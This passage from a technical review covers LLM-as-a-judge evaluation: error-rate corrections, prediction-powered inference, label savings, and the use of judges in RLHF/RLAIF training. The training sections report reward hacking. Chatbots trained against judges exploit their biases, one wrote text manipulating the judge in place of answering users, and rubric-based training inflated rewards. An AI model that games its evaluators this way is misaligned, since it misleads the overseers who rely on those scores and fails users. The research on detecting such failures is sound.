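The fitted model gives three warning signs. The panel may have no clear preference, a judge's stated probability may be uncertain or differ from what the other judges' verdicts predict, or the preference may shift with the condition. Ba and colleagues convert each sign to a percentile z, so that 0.9 means higher than on 90% of items, and combine them:

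risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

Percentiles of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give a risk of 0.70 rather than the simple average of 0.60, so one strong warning counts for more. The table shows how often the panel's majority verdict was wrong, first on all items and then on the half with the lowest risk. The last column shows the lowest error when each of four simpler measures is used instead to select the safest half.

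| Test set | All verdicts | Lowest-risk half | Best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

The risk score clearly separates safer verdicts from riskier ones, but simpler measures provide most of that benefit. The score only ranks verdicts, so a designer still needs labels to find out how many of the unchecked ones are wrong. On Chatbot Arena, where a verdict counted as wrong if the panel disagreed with a visitor's vote, almost a fifth of the verdicts in the safest half were wrong.

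Ba and colleagues report that the score also helps find errors in verdicts that most judges agree on. But q_i represents the panel's consensus, so an error that all the judges share under every condition would produce none of the three signs.

### When the human labels are poor

Most of these methods rely on human labels, which are often poor. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers frequently leave criteria undefined and give annotators vague instructions. Even a well-documented dataset may not offer a fair comparison. The SummEval experts saw five summaries together and rated fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider how well written each sentence was. Later studies showed judges summaries one at a time or in pairs, used scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, and in one case didn't define fluency. The correlation between such a judge and the experts partly reflects their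 different instructions.

*NLG Evaluation* (2026) adds that rating scales seem to work less well for strong texts, where the remaining problems lie in meaning and context. Crowd workers may also use language models to rate texts, in which case a judge might agree with the "human" labels because a similar model produced them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* makes the related criticism that research on judges treats fixed sets of labels as the truth without auditing them.

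How much unreliable human ratings matter depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure which answer users prefer, their votes define the right verdict, and the main remedies are to collect more votes and to sample people who resemble the users. For a question such as whether medical advice is safe, votes are only evidence, and a judge could be right where most raters are wrong. Stronger evidence could come from questions with known answers, tests of whether the judge's score falls when errors are deliberately inserted, or experts who mark specific mistakes instead of giving an overall score. Real outcomes are stronger evidence still. *NLG Evaluation* reports that medical researchers have begun to test text-generating systems in randomised controlled trials, which sometimes give different results from the usual evaluations.

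Poor labels are a reason to improve them rather than do without them, because without an outside standard, a judge's verdicts can be checked only against its own. Calderon and colleagues recommend that researchers report who the annotators were, how they were trained, what instructions they had and how well they agreed, so that readers can assess the labels.

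## How many human labels can a judge save?

The human labels that reveal a judge's errors can also be used to correct its scores. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are good, and can pay experts to label only 200 of them. A judge can score thousands more for little money, but its mistakes distort the estimate. Several methods combine the expert labels with the judge's scores. A natural measure of the judge's contribution is the number of extra human labels that would improve the estimate by the same amount.

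### How a judge distorts a success rate

A judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 80% of bad ones will understate the difference between two chatbots. If 70% of the first chatbot's answers are good, the judge passes 63% of all its answers correctly (0.7 × 0.9) and another 6% by mistake (0.3 × 0.2), so the chatbot appears to succeed 69% of the time. If 60% of the second chatbot's answers are good, the judge passes 54% correctly and 8% by mistake, for a total of 62%, so the real difference of 10 points appears to be 7.

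In symbols, let θ be the true rate, q₁ the share of good answers the judge passes (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of bad answers it fails (its specificity). The judge's pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ

For this judge, p = 0.2 + 0.7θ. The factor 0.7 is q₀ + q₁ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The difference between two chatbots' scores is J times the real difference in their success rates. This judge also overestimates low success rates and underestimates high ones, so a chatbot that succeeds 10% of the time would score 27%, and one that succeeds 95% would score 86.5%.

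Judging more answers doesn't remove this distortion. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems using only the scores of GEMBA, a model judge. The resulting 95% confidence intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for θ gives

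θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The two chatbots' scores become (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7 = 70% and (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates from labelled answers, and this adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

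[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good answers. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 answers from the first chatbot, and people label another 200, of which 140 are good. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval would be 70% ± 2.9 points. With error rates estimated from the 200 labels, it is ± 7.2 points. Averaging the 200 human labels alone gives ± 6.4 points, so in this example the corrected score is less precise than the human labels without the judge.

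Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than human labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, with a true rate of 50% and an unlimited number of judged answers, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

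### When error rates differ between systems

A developer comparing two chatbots could save labels by estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for both, but this is risky because the rates can differ between chatbots. Suppose the second chatbot writes more persuasively, so the judge fails only 60% of its bad answers instead of 80%. Its true rate is still 60%, but the judge now passes 54% + 16% = 70% of its answers, one point more than for the better chatbot. Correcting with the judge's error rates on the first chatbot raises the estimate to 71.4%, which is even further off. Correcting with the judge's error rates on the second chatbot gives the right result, (0.70 − 0.40)/0.50 = 60%.

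Unequal error rates may come from self-preference, or from the judge being less accurate than the models it marks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe an extreme case in which a judge marks two-choice questions using its own answers as the key. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

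A judge with high agreement can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the true labels 95% of the time, it can overstate one model's score by five points and understate the other's by five. So without further assumptions, its ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the models' scores differ by more than ten points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

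| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates involves dividing by a small J, which magnifies the mismatch between the two models. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removes the confident mistake, but the resulting interval is too wide to use.

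Checking whether J differs between the two models helps, but finding no clear difference doesn't prove that a shared correction will be accurate. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids dividing by J. It averages the judge's scores over many unlabelled answers, then adds the average difference between human and judge on a small labelled set:

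θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

Here s is a human score and s̃ is the judge's. The first sum covers the N unlabelled answers and the second covers the n labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 69% of the unlabelled answers. On the labelled ones, it passes 68% and people pass 71%, so the estimate is 69% + 3% = 72%. The judge's systematic error cancels out on average, whatever caused it, so the estimate is unbiased even with a poor judge.

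The variance is

Var(θ̂) = Var(s̃)/N + Var(s̃ − s)/n

The first term is small when the judge scores many answers. The second term depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on how large they are. Correcting a judge that gives every answer exactly one point too many would take very few human labels, because each label would reveal the same error. A judge whose errors vary widely can make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone.

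A weight λ solves this problem by controlling how much the judge counts:

θ̂ = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

The part in brackets detects an unrepresentative sample. If the labelled answers happen to be better than usual, the judge will probably score them higher than the rest, and the formula lowers the human average accordingly. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 this is the original formula. The weight that minimises the variance is

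λ = Cov(s, s̃) / [ (1 + n/N) Var(s̃) ]

It is about 0.62 for the judge in the running example. The table compares the methods for the first chatbot, again with 200 labelled answers and 2,000 unlabelled ones. The last column shows the effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | 95% interval (points) | Effective sample size |
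|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ± 7.2 | 155 |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.4 | 200 |
| PPI | ± 5.4 | 278 |
| PPI with the best weight | ± 4.8 | 355 |

The order of the three methods that use the judge holds in general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that with pass/fail scores and large samples, PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI with the best weight is as precise as any method can be in that setting. Human labels alone rank below PPI with the best weight, but they can rank above or below the other two methods, depending on how accurate the judge is.

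The error-rate correction still has one advantage, which Lee and colleagues emphasise. It doesn't require the labelled answers to be a random sample of the ones under evaluation, as PPI does. Suppose a developer reuses labels for the answers of an older chatbot that was right half of the time, and the judge passed 55% of those answers, five points too many. PPI would subtract five points from the judge's 69% pass rate for the new chatbot and report 64%, although the true rate is 70%. The error-rate formula would still give the true rate, provided the judge passes the same shares of good and bad answers from both chatbots.

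On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI with a weight correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large, and the interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not contain the true value. A second judge gave similar results. When a judge is this poor, the best weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels, so Gemma's lead may have been larger in the labelled sample than overall by chance.

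### What a correlation is worth in labels

With the best weight and an unlimited number of judged answers, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) Var(s)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. The effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation between judge and human | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

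If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with human labels, 200 labels give as precise an estimate as about 392 (200/0.51) would without the judge. Once the judge has scored very many answers, only more human labels or a better judge can improve the estimate.

By the same formula, the share of human labels a judge can save is approximately ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. At a correlation of 0.7, a study that would normally need 200 labels needs at least 102. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to plan for a limited number of judged answers. With ρ² = 0.7 and a target of 200 effective labels, people have to label at least 60 answers. They have to label 65 if the judge scores 2,000 answers in total, and just over 90 if it scores only 400. The plan depends on an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study,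 and if that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few labels.

Gao and colleagues point out that, for comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the human and judge score *differences* on the same inputs. A judge's scores might reflect which questions produce good answers but be a poor guide to which system did better on each. They also recommend giving both systems the same inputs. In their six translation datasets, using different inputs raised the variance of PPI by between 11% and 167% on average.

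### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that a judge can at most double the value of the human labels when it agrees with them no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In their notation, if AG is the rate of agreement and b is the model's true success rate, then

0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b implies ρ² ≤ 0.5

The effective sample size is then at most n/(1 − 0.5) = 2n. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no other unbiased method can beat PPI with the best weight, so better statistics can't raise this limit.

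A judge that passes every answer agrees with people exactly as often as the model succeeds. If the model is right 90% of the time, a real judge with 90% agreement or less does no better by that measure, although its verdicts may still contain some information. How much depends on which mistakes it makes. Consider two judges that each have 90% agreement on 100 answers, 10 of them bad. If the first catches all 10 bad answers but also fails 10 good ones, 200 human labels used with it are worth 360 labels used alone. If the second catches only 5 of the bad answers and fails 5 good ones, the same 200 labels are worth only 249.

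Better judges won't remove the limit for the newest models, because those models improve too. But the theorem rests on several assumptions:

- People and the judge both give pass/fail scores. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPI when the judge gives probabilities, as long as these are recalibrated against human labels.
- The labelled answers are a random sample, and the method doesn't use the content of the questions. Choosing which answers to label can do somewhat better.
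- The judge agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds. This is plausible when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

The last assumption fails most often. It fails for weak models and for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

For this reason, reference answers can have a large effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges the correct answers to difficult exam questions, and the judges graded responses with about 96.5% accuracy. If such a judge were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and graded a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly, ρ² would be 0.86. Then 200 human labels combined with the judge's grades would be worth about 1,430 human labels alone. Experts have to spend time writing the references, but a developer can reuse them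 for every new model.

The assumption also fails when two chatbots are closely matched and the score is a win rate. If b is 50%, any judge better than a coin flip agrees with people more often than that. The saving may still be small, though. If the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, it has to agree with people more than about 85% of the time to more than double the value of the labels.

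### Savings in practice

Measured savings are mostly below the limit. On MMLU's exam questions, Dorner and colleagues used strong models' answers in place of the answer key. This at most doubled the value of each label, except when the strongest judges marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain approached a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, using a judge's probabilities instead of its single answer increased the gain, which rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B.

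Votes between strong chatbots are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes from Chatbot Arena for each pairing. They treated a tenth of the votes as the human labels. J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46. In some cases, intervals from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate, while 90% intervals from weighted PPI were reliable and 27 to 30 points wide. The error-rate correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are of almost no use for telling which chatbot is better.

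Even the PPI intervals look no narrower than intervals from human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. With J this low, the judge could have saved about a fifth of the labels at best, and estimating the weight from so few votes probably added enough error to cancel that saving.

A judge can also help choose which answers people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), a method that used the model's confidence to make this choice made 1,000 human labels worth at least 1,250. Without that step, adding the model's labels sometimes reduced the effective sample size.

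Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend a simpler method:

1. Sort the answers into about ten groups by judge score.
2. Have people label a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size.
3. Average the human labels in each group, then combine the averages according to group size.

On three sets of human preferences, grouping answers by the judge's score before sampling reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. Adding the best possible linear correction, similar to PPI, reduced it by only another 1% to 3.5%. The two methods largely use the same information. Grouping prevents the sample from containing too many high-scoring answers, while PPI corrects for that imbalance afterwards.

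Liu and colleagues also tried taking fewer labels from groups where the judge was confident. The effect ranged from halving the error to raising it by 72% on tests of whether cited evidence supported an answer. In the worst case, the method cut the labels for the judge's highest-scoring group from 25 to five because the judge was almost certain about it, but people accepted only 77% of those answers.

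### Reporting judge-based results

Lee and colleagues ask researchers to correct the judge's score and to give a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from the labelled set as well as the judged one. Fiedler's guidance from 2026 is more detailed. A report should state:

- whether the result is a raw or corrected score, and which correction it uses
- how many labelled answers there were, and whether the compared systems shared them
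- which sources of randomness the interval covers
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals
- for comparisons, the difference in J between the systems, also with an interval.

If J is low or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the estimator that gives the most convenient answer. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests a minimum ρ² of 0.4 between judge and human, at which the human labels are worth about 1.5 times as many labels without a judge. Below that, a developer may reasonably decide that the judge isn't worth using.

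The formulas for confidence intervals also assume a reasonably large labelled sample. Gao and colleagues found that the standard test for PPI could give too many false positives when there are few labels. They suggest a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the differences between systems to see how large a lead chance could produce.

A developer who keeps adding labels until one system looks clearly better also risks a false positive, because an ordinary 95% interval then no longer has a 95% chance of being right. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid when labelling stops this way. The simpler solution is to fix the number of labels in advance.

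## Can a judge's verdicts replace human labels in training?

A sample of human labels can correct a judge's average error as long as the answers stay the same, but training changes them because the model learns to write whatever earns a good verdict. In early experiments, a judge's labels still trained a model about as well as human labels on some tasks. Experiments from 2026 found failures that ordinary tests of agreement had not predicted.

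### From a label to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a number. For a request x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other answer, but 2.13 if it scores two points lower, and training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce it. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

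A judge can supply the labels for either method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ with the probability that an AI model does. If the AI model's probability is biased, no later step removes the bias. A judge can also replace the reward model and score each answer during training. Researchers call both approaches reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

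### Written principles in place of harm labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without collecting human labels of harm, so they wrote 16 principles for a model to apply. In the first stage, a chatbot criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

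Bai and colleagues then gave the judge a conversation, two possible answers marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random, such as choosing the answer that a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. They used the judge's probabilities for A and B as the label, so a pair might be labelled 70% A and 30% B instead of a plain win for A. They collected 182,831 comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the judge replaced human labels only for harm.

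Labels that kept the judge's probabilities worked much better than labels that recorded only the winner. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the resulting chatbot gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%. To fit a 99% label exactly, a reward model has to score the preferred answer 4.6 points higher, compared with only 0.4 points for a 60% label.

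Crowdworkers judged the new chatbots less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained on human harm labels. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human labels. Bai and colleagues had collected them under older instructions that led workers to reward evasive refusals, but told workers in the final test to prefer answers that explained the chatbot's objection. The result shows that written principles are easier to revise than a large set of old labels, not that the judge was more accurate than people.

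When trained for too long, some chatbots also became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for," to most answers to harmful requests.

### Simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used judges to simulate human annotators so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply. They made 13 simulated annotators from several OpenAI models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the training labels at random. Labelling 1,000 pairs cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labelling. Before the random reversals, the simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person.

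The simulator's noise was meant to imitate the inconsistency of real annotators. When Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots on human labels, the chatbots' win rate rose and then fell as training kept pushing up the reward model's score, a pattern called over-optimisation. The noisy simulator reproduced the fall, but a single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

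The simulator was good at predicting which training methods would work. Dubois and colleagues ranked the methods once with simulated labels and evaluation, and once with human labels and evaluation. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 when they excluded existing models such as ChatGPT, which they had evaluated but not trained.

It was much worse at training a chatbot for people to use. The table shows how often people preferred each chatbot's answers to text-davinci-003's.

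| Labels used for training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Human labels | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators with noise | 43% |

The noisy labels brought no improvement. The single GPT-4 prompt gave about half the benefit of human labels, but the five-point gap between the two is only about two standard errors of the difference, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A designer therefore needs to decide whether a judge should imitate human inconsistency, which helps in testing methods, or avoid it, which helps in training the final model.

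### AI and human labels compared

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human labels directly. Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and chatbot replies, and the researchers trained a much smaller PaLM 2 model on either those labels or human ones. People then evaluated the trained models' outputs.

| Human evaluation | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
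|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness were small enough to be due to chance. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, which people tend to like. Correcting for length lowered the win rates on summaries to 61% and 59%, so part of the gain over the starting model came from length. The two kinds of label were still about equally useful after the correction. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

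They also tested the labelling prompt. The basic version is little more than a request to pick the better answer, while the detailed version resembles the instructions that human annotators receive. The table shows how often the labels from some of the prompts matched human preferences.

| Labelling prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
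| Basic, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Basic, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Each task had only 3,000 to 4,000 test pairs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. Examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight examples lowered accuracy on summaries to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 sampled explanations also lowered that accuracy, to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with larger drops at higher temperatures. Averaging usually helps a judge, but here the sampled explanations may have been worse than the single most likely one.

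The judge's size affected its agreement with human preferences far more than the prompt did. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people about summaries only 62.7% of the time. Yet people preferred summaries from a model trained on its labels to the starting model's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for a model trained on the large judge's labels. One possible reason is that random label errors, unlike systematic ones, partly cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs.

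In another experiment, the small judge directly scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, using the mean read-out and no reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the model trained on the same judge's labels 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. A reward model learns from answers written before training starts, so its scores can become less reliable as the chatbot's writing changes. A judge that scores answers directly avoids this problem.

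### Why small errors become targets

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Training on a judge's verdicts raises the judge's score, whether the outputs get better or only appeal more to the judge's biases. Researchers call the second case reward hacking.

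Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns top marks regardless of the rest. A validation sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing no such answer, so validation will probably miss the flaw. But if a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance at least one contains the phrase. Reinforcement learning can make the phrase more common, because each high score it earns makes the model more likely to use it again.

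Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the definition of quality and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then optimised a chatbot against a small reward model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the best, the gold score followed

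R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, all of the gain is gone.

The fall in quality must have a cause other than ordinary random error, such as rare answers that the reward model greatly overrates. If quality and error were independent and followed bell curves with equal spread, half of any increase in the score would be real, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never decline. In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early.

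Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once the data is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. Allowing more divergence without more data risks over-optimisation. A judge makes extra comparisons cheap, but the comparisons in this study came from the model that defined quality. Extra labels from a biased judge would mostly describe its bias more precisely.

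### Reasoning judges in training

A judge that reasons before its verdict is often more accurate, so it might also be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests whose answers a program can't check. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, one large model defined quality. Here gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately. The researchers trained most of the reasoning judges first to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then with rewards for accurate scores.

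Each judge then supplied the rewards for training small chatbots, and gpt-oss-120b graded the chatbots on 1,000 new requests. The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | High final scores from gpt-oss-120b too? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14B | 0.878 | No |
| Ordinary, 14B, with rubrics | 0.897 | No |
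| Reasoning, 8B, without copied reasoning | 0.860 | No |
| Reasoning, 4B, with copied reasoning | 0.859 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 8B, with copied reasoning | 0.893 | Yes |

Agreement on fixed answers didn't predict the outcome of training. The ordinary judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the chatbots trained on its verdicts got almost perfect scores from it and poor scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger ordinary judges delayed this failure, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

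The chatbots trained with the two successful reasoning judges looked much better, but reading their answers revealed a problem. In all 100 examples the researchers inspected from one chatbot, it ignored the user's request and wrote text that manipulated the judge. Gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores when its judging prompt was changed to target this trick. The trick also worked on a different judge with a different format. In the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this 8-billion-parameter chatbot's answers over those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which placed the chatbot above Gemini 2.5.

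So the reasoning judges were better only according to gpt-oss-120b's scores, which no longer measured quality. Copying the large model's reasoning may have given the small judges the same weaknesses, so that outputs with undeserved high scores from a small judge also got them from the large one. This is a conjecture, but it fits the failure of the judge trained without copied reasoning. GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that many models share some of these weaknesses, so adding a second judge from another company would not reliably reveal them.

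### Rubrics as rewards

Reinforcement learning works well in maths and coding, where a program can check the result. Rubrics offer a way to extend it to questions such as medical advice. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria for mistakes can have negative weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right treatment, 3 for its side effects and 2 for when to see a doctor, and subtracts 4 for a dangerous claim. The maximum is 10 points, so an answer with the right treatment, advice on when to see a doctor and the dangerous claim scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics can also help when answers can be checked, for example by penalising bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

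Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways rubric-based training can go wrong. The judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't, or the rubric may leave out part of what makes an answer good. To detect the judge's errors, they compared its verdicts with those of three strong models from different families. Training with weak judges produced large gains in reward that the three models mostly didn't confirm. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. Stronger judges made this much less common but didn't eliminate it.

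A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge with the rubric preferred the answers of one of Mahmoud and colleagues' trained models on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should mention. The trained model mentioned more of them, but its answers became less concise and less accurate. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so human ratings would make this evidence stronger. However, such judges are usually biased towards long, detailed answers, which should have favoured the trained model.

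Developers can repair defects in the rubric before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), or vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the model can't keep optimising for exactly the same list.

### When the less accurate judge trains the better model

A reward is useful in training only if it distinguishes between the answers the model writes. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues showed that this ability can matter more than the judge's accuracy. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. The judge either marked each criterion true or false, or rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer met it. They measured accuracy by comparing the judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models.

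With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. The training method explains how this is possible. The model being trained writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. With four equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only five different rewards, while ratings allow 41. Ratings produced fewer ties in every setting.

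The benefit was small, averaging about one point out of 100, and it depended on the judge. With Qwen2.5-3B, a weaker judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final models, so the results may partly reflect preferences it shares with the smaller model in its family. Zhang and colleagues show that a more accurate judging method is not always more useful for training, but they don't show that ratings are generally better.

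Changing how many criteria the judge considered at once did move accuracy and usefulness in the same direction. Checking all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced a better model after training in only six of 16 comparisons.

Lee and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in their reward models. The detailed prompt with reasoning gave more accurate labels than the basic prompt, and people preferred summaries from the model trained on those labels 59% of the time. But the reward model built from the same labels predicted human preferences less accurately (74.2% compared with 77.9%). A developer who chose between the two reward models by accuracy would have picked the one that trained the worse summariser. This was a single pair of models, and correcting for summary length reduced the 59% to 55%.

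### Models that judge their own answers

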